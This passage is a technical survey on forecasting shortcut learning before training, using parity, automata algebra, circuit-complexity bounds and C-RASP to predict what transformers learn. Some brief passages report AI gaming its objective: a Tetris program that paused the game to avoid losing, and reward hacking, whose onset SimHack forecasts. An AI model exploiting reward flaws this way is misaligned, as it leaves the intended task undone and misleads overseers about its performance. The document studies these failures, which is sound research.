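# Forecasting shortcut learning from the formal structure of a task before training

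## What is to be forecast, and what may be known before training

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system does well on its training task by following a rule that its designers did not intend. The system looks correct while conditions resemble those of training, and it goes wrong when they change. A network that seems to recognise cows may be responding to the grass around them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its modern name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that it explained many seemingly separate failures, including a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray and a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. Earlier researchers had described the same problem under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to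 do arithmetic.

Engineers usually find shortcuts by testing the trained system on unfamiliar inputs. There is less research on whether shortcuts can be predicted from the formal structure of the task before training starts.

### Terms

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some define it by its failure under changed conditions, others by the lack of a causal link between feature and label. The definitions below follow the first usage.

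The *task specification* formally describes a task's inputs, its correct outputs or rewards, and its dynamics if actions change the situation. It does not describe the learner. The *training distribution* is the set of inputs or environments supplied in training, with their frequencies. The *learner* is the combination of the architecture (the layout of the network), the initial weights and the training algorithm. One specification can be paired with many training distributions, and each distribution with many learners.

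The *intended solution* is the rule the designers want, which stays correct when conditions change. A *shortcut* is a rule that does well on the training distribution but fails where it gives a different answer from the intended solution. The *proxy* is the feature or goal that a shortcut tracks in place of the intended one. An image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them, for example, uses grass as a proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which the right-hand end of a game level served as a proxy for the coin that always lay there.

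A *forecast* is a prediction fixed before the training run it describes. An explanation worked out after the run does not count, however convincing it is.

### Parity, a running example

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A light switch is enough to solve it. The light is off at the start, and only a 1 flips the switch. If the light is on at the end, the number of 1s is odd.

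A finite automaton is the mathematical version of such a device. It has a finite set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol together determine the next state:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the symbol at step t, q_t is the state after reading it, and δ is the transition function. A start state and a set of accepting states complete the definition. The parity automaton has two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even*, changes state at each 1, stays in the same state at each 0, and accepts if it ends in *odd*. On the input 10110, it starts in *even*, moves through *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd* and *odd*, and accepts, since the string has three 1s. An automaton's language is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts it. Some easily described tasks are not regular. For example, no finite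 automaton can recognise the strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, because the first block can be any length and a fixed number of states cannot distinguish all the possible lengths.

The two-state automaton fully specifies the task for strings of every length, but it doesn't specify which strings training will supply. Suppose every training string has 100 symbols, each a 0 or a 1 with equal chance. More than 99% of such strings contain between 35 and 65 ones. One shortcut is to count the ones and look up the answer in a table that runs from 35 to 65. This rule will almost never err in training, but it has no answer for a string with 90 ones.

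Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, found much the same failure in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained the networks on random strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from one half, and the networks did badly on counts that training had not covered. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state symbol by symbol, kept perfect accuracy.

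In that paper's title, Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a network that computes an automaton exactly in far fewer layers than the input has symbols. Calling this a *shallow solution* avoids confusion with the ordinary sense of "shortcut". For example, adding up all the 1s at once and taking the remainder on division by two is a shallow solution to parity, and it is right on every string. It becomes a shortcut in the ordinary sense if the network has learned the remainders only for the sums that came up in training.

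### Why a good score cannot settle the matter

Engineers normally hold back a random part of their data and test the trained system on it. The held-back inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If two rules agree on every input that distribution can produce, no sample from it, however large, will contain a case on which they differ. The lookup table for parity is slightly easier to detect because it errs on rare strings, but it would still score above 99%.

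Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the point with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new images of the same kind. A simple fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and category. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

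They used such cases to build a nested classification of rules. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also fit new data from the same distribution. Of these, the intended solution also works on data that differ systematically from the training set, while shortcuts fail. Only a test on such data can distinguish the two, and to design one, someone must first think of the relevant difference.

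Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define shortcuts in a way that comes closer to a forecast. They consider an idealised learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its training examples, under a fixed measure of rule length. They call a rule a shortcut if it matches the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. In the earlier example of equal blocks of 0s and 1s, suppose the learner trains on all 31 binary strings of at most four symbols, including the empty string. Only 01 and 0011 belong to the language. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits the training set but rejects every longer string in the language. If that rule has a shorter description than a general comparison of block lengths, the learner will choose it.

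On this account, a forecast can in principle be made by finding the rules that fit the training inputs and picking the shortest. But the measure of length depends on the learner, and nobody knows how to write it down exactly for a real network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that two different rules classified identically. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, but they differed in which rule they followed on strings where the two rules disagreed. The random seed was one of the factors that influenced which rule a network followed.

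Sometimes the training data favour the proxy. Researchers usually call the input property that defines the label the *core feature*, and another property that merely correlates with the label in training a *spurious feature*. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more narrowly, in terms of conditional dependence, as one that carries information about the label that the core feature lacks in training but carries no such information in deployment. A predictor that ignores such a feature will usually lose some accuracy on the training distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a medical judgement that may have rested on information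 that was not in the image.

The stars and moons example does not meet this narrower definition. Shape fully determines the label, so location adds no information, and the preference for location came from the network. A forecaster who knows the training distribution can predict reliance on the ink with little knowledge of the learner, but predicting reliance on location also requires knowing something about the network.

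### Whether, which and when

A forecast may cover whether a learner will adopt a shortcut, which proxy the shortcut will track, or when in training it will take over.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for predicting whether transformers will show *length generalization* on a regular language, that is, stay correct on sequences longer than any seen in training. The procedure checks whether C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, can express the task. C-RASP cannot express parity, so the procedure predicts that transformers will fail to generalize on it. This prediction doesn't specify what the network will do instead, and its accuracy needs to be compared with a fair baseline. If transformers fail on nearly every task in a test set, a forecaster who always predicts failure will score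 well.

Naming the proxy is harder, since there may be very many candidates. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in language models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models towards one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the others changed. Training for cooperation, for instance, made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Forecasting these side effects also requires picking out, from a long list, what else training will change, although the side effects are not proxies in the strict sense. Hunter and colleagues conclude that such generalization remains hard to predict.

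The question of when a model will learn a shortcut is most pressing for *reward hacking*, in which a model obtains reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts are hacks. The paper forecasts a probability distribution over steps instead of a single number, because repeated runs with identical settings reach the threshold at different times.

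### Five levels of knowledge

Of two equally accurate forecasts, one can be much more useful than the other, depending on what information the forecaster had. The scale below has five levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the forecaster knows | For parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task specification alone | The two-state automaton |
| 2 | Also the training distribution | Random strings of 100 symbols, with equal chances of 0 and 1 |
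| 3 | Also the architecture | A transformer with a given number of layers |
| 4 | Also measurements on the untrained or pretrained model | The model's answers to parity questions before training |
| 5 | Also smaller reference runs | Training records of smaller transformers on the same task |

Each study in the later sections is placed on this scale at the highest level of knowledge its forecast uses, even if the forecast skips a lower level. The procedure of Yang, Veseli and colleagues is at level 3 because it uses the language and what is known about transformers, though it ignores the frequencies of the training strings. Deng and colleagues work at level 5. They may sample from the target model before reinforcement learning begins and may study reference runs, but they see no update or checkpoint from the run they are forecasting. Li and colleagues also predict behaviour on unseen inputs,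 but they use attention patterns inside networks that have finished training, so their method is not on the scale.

Anyone designing a task can make a level 1 forecast before there is a dataset or a model. Such a forecast is also the least likely to succeed. In the parity table, for example, the range from 35 to 65 comes from the training distribution and is not in the automaton. Geirhos and colleagues held that what a network learns easily depends on the combination of its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. A forecaster at level 3 will often know all four but may still be unable to work out their combined effect. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues thought strong claims about how training method and architecture interact were possible only in simple cases.

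A single study by Hunter and colleagues allows a rough comparison of levels. They scored forecasts of the side effects of fine-tuning by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation.

- The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment and the definitions of the traits, reached about 0.35 at best. Its forecasts were the same for every model, which corresponds to level 2.
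- Instructing the model under study to show the trait, without training it, and observing what else changed gave 0.58. This is a level 4 measurement.
- Running the same fine-tuning on other models gave 0.71. This is level 5 in kind, although the other models were not always smaller.

More information did not always help. In another level 4 measurement, the experimenters showed one instruction-tuned model a few examples of the trait in its prompt. The resulting changes predicted those from fine-tuning at only 0.16. Deng and colleagues likewise found that a model's rate of hacking before training did not determine when hacking would take over.

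### Three structural properties

*Memory demand* is how much information about past input a system must keep to answer correctly. For a finite automaton, it depends on the number of states. Parity takes two states, so one bit is enough however long the string is.

*Algebraic or compositional structure* is the way the parts of a task combine. The parts may be the effects of successive symbols or the answers to sub-problems. In parity, for example, two 1s cancel out. The *syntactic monoid* of a language is the smallest algebra of input effects that can recognize it, and for parity it has two elements, "change state" and "do nothing".

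The *credit-assignment horizon* is the number of steps between an action and the reward that depends on it. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, the horizon of the first move is the length of the game.

Memory demand and credit-assignment horizon are easy to confuse because both extend over time. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) formally defined each and estimated both by hand for some thirty reinforcement-learning tasks, using only the task definitions. In their Passive T-Maze, an agent must recall its first observation up to 1,500 steps later, but the benefit of a good action is immediate. In an older task, Umbrella Length, the best policy needs only the current observation, but the consequences of the first choice arrive at the end of the episode. These are level 1 measurements, and even at this level, Ni and colleagues could say only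 that the memory demand was long in more complex environments such as Memory Maze, not determine its exact length.

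## Theory: the algebra of sequential tasks and what transformers can compute

A recurrent network can follow a finite automaton by updating its state once per symbol. A transformer instead processes all the symbols in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, usually with far fewer layers than the input has symbols. Whether so few layers can produce the right answer depends on the algebra of how the symbols' effects combine. A forecaster can study this algebra from the task specification before any training.

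### Semiautomata, groups and solvability

A *semiautomaton* is a finite automaton with a set of states Q but no accepting states. Liu and colleagues studied the task of simulating one. Given a start state and the input symbols σ_1, …, σ_T, the network must output the state after each symbol, q_1, …, q_T.

Each symbol σ acts as a function on the states, sending every state to its successor. Reading a string composes the functions of its symbols. The functions produced by all input strings form the *transformation semigroup*. For the smallest automaton that recognizes a language, this semigroup together with the identity function is the language's syntactic monoid.

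The mod-2 counter behind parity has two states, and its symbols mean only "change state" or "do nothing". The flip-flop, a one-bit memory, also has two states, but its symbols mean "write 1", "write 2" and "leave alone", so its state is the last value written. In a larger example, each symbol rearranges a row of five objects. With enough different symbols, input sequences can produce all 120 permutations, a set called S5. The 60 permutations that consist of an even number of swaps form a smaller set called A5.

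A semigroup is a *group* if it has a do-nothing element and every element can be undone by some element. The counter and the permutations form groups. The flip-flop doesn't, because writing a value permanently erases the old one.

A group is commutative if the order of its operations never matters. It is *solvable* if it breaks down into commutative pieces. Formally, a solvable group has a chain of subgroups from the trivial group up to the whole group, each normal in the next, such that the quotient of each subgroup by the one before it is commutative. (A subgroup N is normal if gN = Ng for every element g of the larger group. The quotient is the group formed by treating elements that differ only by an element of N as the same.) The permutations of four objects, S4, break down into commutative pieces with 2, 3, 2 and 2 elements. A5 is not commutative, and its only normal subgroups are itself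 and the trivial group, so it can't be broken down into smaller pieces. It is the smallest non-solvable group, and S5 contains it.

Solvability has little to do with how much memory a task needs. Tracking one ball under five cups takes only five states, or less than three bits, but the shuffles of the cups generate a non-solvable group. (Liu and colleagues give 60 states as the minimum for a non-solvable semiautomaton, but they count every arrangement as a state.) A counter modulo 1,000 needs 1,000 states, but its group is commutative and therefore solvable.

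### A shallow solution for every automaton

Liu and colleagues first proved that a transformer can simulate any semiautomaton on inputs of length T with about log₂ T layers. Their construction composes the symbols' transition functions instead of tracking states one step at a time. In the first layer, each position composes its own symbol's function with that of the position before it. In the second layer, it composes the result with the one from two positions back, and later layers reach back four positions, then eight, and so on. Each position covers eight symbols after three layers and 128 after seven. Applying the composed function to the start state gives the current state. This works because function composition is associative, so the steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

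For some tasks, the number of layers need not grow with the input. Parity is the simplest of these tasks. On the input 10110, the running sums are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the states are *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd*, *odd*. A transformer can compute these states in one layer. An attention head that weights all earlier positions equally computes the running sums in parallel, up to a scaling factor, and the feed-forward block converts each sum into its remainder on division by two. The flip-flop also takes one layer, in which attention picks out the most recent "write" symbol.

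Non-commutative tasks need these components in sequence. For example, suppose a walker on a ring of four positions can "advance" or "reverse direction". The order of the commands matters, so counting each command is not enough. But the walker's direction at any moment depends only on the parity of the number of reversals so far. One stage can compute the directions, which turns each "advance" into +1 or −1, and a second stage can add these steps modulo 4. If the walker starts at position 0 and the commands are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance, the steps are +1, +1, 0, −1, 0 and +1, so it ends at position 2.

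Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite semiautomaton can be decomposed in this general way. The components are flip-flops and simple groups, which are groups that do not break down further. They form a cascade, in which each component reads the original input and the states of the components before it. A semiautomaton is solvable if all the groups in its decomposition are solvable, in which case the only simple groups required are counters modulo a prime. Liu and colleagues used this theorem to build transformers for all solvable semiautomata. The depth of these transformers does not grow with the length of the input. It does grow with the number of states, |Q|, at most in proportion to |Q|² log |Q|. Their width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states.

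### The lower bound

The cascade construction fails for A5 and S5, and there is good reason to think that no other constant-depth construction exists. The argument uses two classes of polynomial-size Boolean circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose gates can have any number of inputs and compute majority votes. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers stored to order log T bits of precision computes only functions in TC⁰. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that multiplying out a sequence of elements from a non-solvable group is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a constant-depth transformer of polynomial width could do this for sequences of all lengths, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal.

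Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) relies on no other unproved assumption, and it strengthens the bound of Liu and colleagues in a way that matters for forecasting. The earlier bound implies only that a constant-depth transformer must fail on some inputs, which could be very rare. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that on uniformly random sequences from A5, the transformer's accuracy must approach 1 in 60, the rate of random guessing.

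Their proof converts a hard input into a random one. Given elements g_1, …, g_n, draw random elements h_0, …, h_n and replace each g_i by h_{i−1}⁻¹ g_i h_i. The new sequence is uniformly random, and in its product the neighbouring h's cancel, leaving h_0⁻¹ (g_1 ⋯ g_n) h_n. The original product can then be recovered using h_0 and h_n. If a constant-depth circuit did even slightly better than chance on random sequences, it could be run on many randomized copies of any input, and comparing the recovered products would identify the true one. By assumption, no constant-depth circuit can compute the product for every input.

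### What training found

These theorems concern what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights. To see what training finds, Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata, using random input sequences of 100 symbols. They supplied the correct state at every position and drew fresh sequences throughout. The networks could not memorize the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences. For each task and depth, they reported the highest share of positions with the right state across 20 runs.

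Every task reached 99%, including the non-solvable ones. The table shows how many layers this took for seven of the groups.

| Group | Elements | Solvable | Layers needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Ring of four positions with a direction | 8 | Yes | 3 |
| Quaternion group | 8 | Yes | 6 |
| Even permutations of five objects (A5) | 60 | No | 7 |
| Even permutations of four objects (A4) | 12 | Yes | 10 |
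| Permutations of four objects (S4) | 24 | Yes | 13 |
| Permutations of five objects (S5) | 120 | No | 13 |

Algebra explains part of this ordering. The ring and the quaternion group (the numbers ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k under multiplication) are the same size, but the quaternion group has a more complicated decomposition and needed twice as many layers. A nine-cell corridor with walls at both ends, whose semigroup contains only trivial groups, needed just two layers.

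However, solvability does not predict which groups needed more layers. A5 is non-solvable but needed fewer layers than A4, its solvable subgroup. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels for A5 may have been more informative, since each one identifies one of 60 states instead of one of 12. Experiments at this length also do not test the lower bound, because the divide-and-conquer solution needs only seven layers for 100 symbols, so a 16-layer network is more than deep enough even for S5. The failures of seven-layer networks on A4 and S4, where accuracy was 90.9% and 50.8%, are more surprising because a solution of that depth exists for a transformer with slightly different layers.

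He and colleagues trained small transformers on A5 at several lengths and found the limit that the theorem implies. With two layers, accuracy had collapsed at 16 symbols, and with four layers at 64. An eight-layer network still scored 0.886 at 64. In long sequences, the networks kept the running product correct for about 8 symbols with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

### Exact in principle, brittle as learned

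The one-layer solution to parity is correct on every string up to the length it was built for, but the trained networks seem to have learned the remainders only for common sums. In the experiments on unusual counts, the training strings had 40 symbols, so more than 99% of them contained between 12 and 28 ones. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it needs only the current state, which has two values, and both appear many times in every training string.

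The construction therefore suggested in advance which strings would cause errors. However, low counts caused more errors than high ones, although every string passes through low counts near its start. Liu and colleagues think the networks had associated each count with the positions where it usually occurred. Randomly shifting the position labels during training greatly reduced these errors. It also improved accuracy on strings longer than 40 symbols, though not to 100%.

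The recurrent networks in these experiments were LSTMs, a standard type. Besides handling unusual counts, they kept 100% accuracy on strings of up to 128 symbols. They also needed less supervision. When the experimenters hid most of the intermediate states during training, the transformers' accuracy on S5 fell sharply, but the LSTMs' accuracy did not.

In scratchpad training, an early form of chain of thought, a transformer can imitate a recurrent network by writing down each state before computing the next. The transformer then computes only one transition at a time, but this requires one pass through the network per symbol. In the parity experiments, the scratchpad alone did not improve length generalization, because the network could still count instead of using the states it had written. When Liu and colleagues also biased attention towards recent positions, the transformer matched the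 LSTM on unusual counts and on longer strings.

The scratchpad also removes the obstacle for non-solvable groups. He and colleagues trained transformers to write out the running product on A5, and the transformers were correct at every length up to 128. Replacing the written products with filler reduced accuracy to between 0.015 and 0.019, about the chance level of 0.017. Writing only every second product, or fewer, also left accuracy at chance.

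### Expressible but hard to learn

Parity is in TC⁰, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built by hand a transformer that computes it, but they could not get training to find the same solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attributed the gap to the task's sensitivity, which is how much the output depends on changes to single input bits. This property is separate from whether a transformer can solve the task.

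The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of single bits that change f(x) when flipped. The *average sensitivity* of f is the mean of this number over all strings of length n:

as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_x s(x, f)

Flipping any bit changes the parity of a string, so on 51 bits the average sensitivity of parity is 51. Majority is the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Flipping a given bit changes the answer only if the other 50 bits split evenly between 1s and 0s, which has probability C(50, 25)/2⁵⁰, or about 0.112. Multiplying by 51 gives an average sensitivity of about 5.7. Average sensitivity grows in proportion to the string length n for parity, but only in proportion to √n for majority. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at every length.

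When attention spreads over n positions, each bit contributes only about 1/n of the result. For one bit to flip the answer, the network must magnify a tiny difference, either through large weights or through layer normalization, which rescales each vector and can greatly enlarge small differences. Small errors in the weights can then change how much the network magnifies the difference. Hahn and Rofin proved that this is unavoidable for functions with high average sensitivity, as_n(f). If the weights of a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 and −1 are shifted slightly in a random direction, the mean squared change in its output on long enough strings is at least about as_n(f)/n. For parity this ratio is 1, the same change as replacing every output with 0. For majority it tends to 0 as n grows, so the theorem sets no such limit.

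The weights that compute parity thus sit in a very narrow valley of the training loss, and the valley narrows as strings get longer. The valley is hard to find by training, and a network that ends up slightly away from the minimum will fail on longer strings even if the exact minimum would have generalized.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments were consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect rose steadily with length, while for majority and the first-bit task it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely rose. When the transformer computed parity with a scratchpad, the effect stayed low even at around 300 bits, because each step then depends only on the previous state and one new symbol.

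In another experiment, which bears more directly on shortcuts, they generated random functions on 10-bit strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and used the trained networks to label the rest. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and sensitivity was lower when the networks had seen fewer examples. So when several rules fit the training data, a forecaster has some reason to expect a transformer to learn a less sensitive one. Sensitivity may not identify which rule that is, because many different rules can have the same sensitivity.

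These findings are compatible with Liu and colleagues' success in training transformers on parity with 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues supplied the state after every symbol, so each string also contained many shorter, easier cases, whereas Hahn and Rofin gave one label per string. Liu and colleagues also reported the best of 20 runs. The median run reached only 83% on parity with two layers and 86% with 12.

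Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their proof covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, while most language models attend only to earlier positions. They also acknowledge that it describes the shape of the loss but not the path training takes across it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a network can express and what it learns in a family of recurrent models. With several layers, these models can in theory track some non-commutative groups, but in practice they often fail to learn them.

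### The order in which a network learns a group

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) analysed training itself, for a much simpler network. It has two layers, starts from weights close to zero, and learns to output the product of k elements of a finite group. They proved that the network learns the group in separate stages, under one simplifying assumption about how its units behave.

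Each stage adds one *irreducible representation*, one of the basic patterns into which any function on the group splits. For a counter these are waves of different frequencies, as in ordinary Fourier analysis. Commutative groups have only one-dimensional patterns, and other groups also have patterns of higher dimension, which capture the effect of order. The network next learns whichever remaining pattern ρ has the highest value of

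‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C_ρ n_ρ)^((k−1)/2)

where ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the strength of the pattern in the numerical encoding of the group elements, n_ρ is its dimension, and C_ρ is 1 for patterns with real values and 2 for the rest. The forecaster can compute all of this before training.

If the encoding gives every element its own coordinate, all patterns are equally strong, and the preference among them depends only on their dimension. For A4, the one-dimensional patterns amount to a count modulo 3, which doesn't depend on order, and a three-dimensional pattern holds the rest of the answer. The formula predicts a preference for the count that grows with sequence length, from about 1.2 to 1 for products of two elements to about 6.2 to 1 for products of ten.

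He and colleagues observed something similar in transformers. They used a group that combines A4 with a counter modulo 5. It has 60 elements, like A5, but is solvable, so an exact constant-depth solution exists. Without a scratchpad, four-layer networks scored 1/4 on sequences of 128 elements. A network would get the same score by working out everything that depends only on counts, which narrows the answer to four elements, and then guessing among them. The theorem concerns a different architecture, so it does not explain the transformers' behaviour. Still, both results suggest that counts are the first place to look for a proxy in a task where order matters.

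In Marchetti and colleagues' construction, the width of the two-layer network grows exponentially with the sequence length k. For a counter modulo 5, it uses 12 hidden units to add two numbers and 11,264 to add ten. In 2,205 training runs on counters, the width needed for success followed the same exponential trend. Recurrent networks can avoid this growth by taking k steps, and deeper networks by using about log₂ k layers. The proof shows that efficient solutions exist for these architectures, but not that training reaches them.

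### What a forecaster can take from the theorems

Most of these results combine the task specification with an architecture, so they are at level 3, although the solvability theorems do not use the frequencies of the training strings. Their firmest forecasts are of failure. They predict that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no scratchpad will eventually collapse in accuracy on a non-solvable task as inputs get longer, whatever the training data, but the theorem does not specify the length at which this will happen. The figures of 8, 30 and 110 symbols came from training runs, and extrapolating them to a deeper network would be a level 5 forecast.

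A proof that a shallow solution exists does not support a comparable forecast that a model will succeed. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters group problems worded as a series of rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% on A5, even for four rotations. The models did just as badly on addition modulo 60, which a single layer can compute exactly.

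Predicting the specific proxy also requires guessing which solution the network will approximate. For parity, guessing that it would approximate a count led to the right prediction about unusual strings. But the divide-and-conquer solution to the same task doesn't use a count, and the theorems do not determine which of the two a network will learn. TC⁰ is also too broad a class for predicting length generalization, since it includes parity. C-RASP excludes parity and is closer to what transformers learn in practice.

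## Experiments: predicting which formal languages transformers learn fully

C-RASP is currently the best basis for predicting which formal languages transformers will length-generalize on. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024.

### Programs that count

A C-RASP program computes a list of values at each position i of a string. Some values are true or false, such as whether the symbol at i is an a. Others are integers, such as the number of a's up to i. The program can combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not", add, subtract and compare integers, and count the positions up to i at which a previously computed value is true. It accepts the string if the last value in the list is true at the final position.

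The language (ab)* contains the strings that repeat ab any number of times. This program recognizes it:

```
balance(i) = (number of a's up to i) − (number of b's up to i)
ok(i)      = balance(i) is 0 or 1
errors(i)  = number of positions up to i where ok is false
accept(i)  = errors(i) is 0 and balance(i) is 0
```

On abab, the balance runs 1, 0, 1, 0, and the program accepts. On abba, it runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third position counts as an error and the program rejects, even though the string has as many a's as b's. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program of the same form, with an upper limit of 4 instead of 1, that recognizes brackets nested up to four deep.

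C-RASP has no operation for the remainder on division, so a program cannot directly test whether a count is even. It also cannot look up the most recent position with some property, as a flip-flop requires. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the other operations cannot make up for these gaps, so parity and the flip-flop are both outside C-RASP, even in an extended version for transformers with positional encodings. The extended version can also test whether a position is even and which symbol came just before it. This lets it recognize strings of a's of even length by checking the last position, which basic C-RASP cannot do.

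### A guarantee under idealized training

Huang and colleagues also proved that an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs on any task in C-RASP. For each n, this learner considers transformers that can read up to n symbols. It keeps those that reproduce the target rule exactly on every input of up to n/2 symbols, then picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on position and links distant symbols. For each such task, once n exceeds some length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols.

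The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program corresponds to a solution whose complexity stays below a fixed bound however large n is, so the learner never needs to exceed that bound by more than 1/n. Only finitely many algorithms have complexity within such a bound. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the learner discards it once training covers that input, so only correct algorithms are left after finitely many steps.

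Unlike this idealized setup, real training samples the short strings instead of covering them all, and gradient descent may not find the simplest network that fits them. The theorem also gives no value for N₀, and it supports positive forecasts much better than negative ones. If no transformer of bounded complexity can express a task, the complexity of the chosen transformers must grow without limit, but they might still generalize from n/2 to n. The evidence that transformers fail outside C-RASP is therefore mostly experimental.

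The first such evidence came from 17 regular languages that earlier researchers had assembled. Huang and colleagues found programs in the extended C-RASP for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if the network was right at every step. The transformers generalized to the longer strings only on the 13 languages with programs. The sample was small, though, and each language needed its own program or proof.

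### A quick test by hand

For regular languages, Yang, Veseli and colleagues replaced this case-by-case work with an algorithm in August 2026. They also proved a simpler test, which every regular language in basic C-RASP must pass. It uses the syntactic monoid, whose elements are the effects that input strings can have, and it has two conditions:

- The monoid must be *aperiodic*, which means that repeating any effect eventually stops making a difference.
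- Each *R-class* may contain at most one idempotent. Two effects are in the same R-class if further input can turn each of them into the other. An effect is *idempotent* if applying it twice is the same as applying it once.

In parity, repeating "change state" alternates between the two effects forever, so the monoid is not aperiodic and parity fails.

In the flip-flop, repeating any effect changes nothing further, so both writes are idempotent and the monoid is aperiodic. But "write 1" followed by "write 2" has the same effect as "write 2" alone, and "write 2" followed by "write 1" has the same effect as "write 1" alone. Both writes belong to one R-class, so the flip-flop fails the condition that each R-class contain only one element.

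The language (ab)* has six effects: those of the empty string, a, b, ab and ba, and a "dead" effect for strings such as aa that can't occur in any string of the language. The monoid is aperiodic, since repeating a gives the dead effect, which further repeats don't change, and repeating ab gives ab. Adding b to a gives ab, and adding a to ab gives aba, which has the same effect as a, so a and ab share an R-class in which only ab is idempotent. Similarly, b and ba share an R-class in which only ba is idempotent. The empty string and the dead effect each have their own class, so the language passes.

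### The full procedure

A language can pass the quick test without being in C-RASP. The full procedure determines whether the language is in C-RASP by looking for counts that reveal the state of the automaton. It has an algebraic version and a version that works directly on automata, which is easier to follow.

The procedure gives each symbol an integer weight and keeps a running total. The total can identify the state only if it returns to the same value whenever the automaton returns to the same state. Totals that can grow without limit do not help, because in a long enough string they pass every threshold the program can check. The weights around every loop must therefore add up to zero, which gives a set of linear equations. If these equations have a useful solution, the total separates some of the states. The procedure then looks for a new total in which a symbol's weight can also depend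 on the totals already found. It does this for each group of states that can all reach one another. The language is in C-RASP if and only if the procedure eventually separates all the states.

Neither parity nor the flip-flop has a useful total of weights. In parity, two 1s return the automaton to its starting state, so twice the weight of a 1 must be zero. In the flip-flop, writing the value already stored leaves the state unchanged, so each write must have weight zero.

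Two very similar languages show why more than one round can be necessary. Strings in (ab+bbaa)* consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in (ab+aabb)* of the blocks ab and aabb. In both, the block ab forces a and b to have opposite weights. Taking +1 for a and −1 for b gives these totals partway through a block:

| Read so far in the block | Total in (ab+bbaa)* | Read so far in the block | Total in (ab+aabb)* |
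|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| a | 1 | a | 1 |
| b | −1 | aa | 2 |
| bb | −2 | aab | 1 |
| bba | −1 | | |

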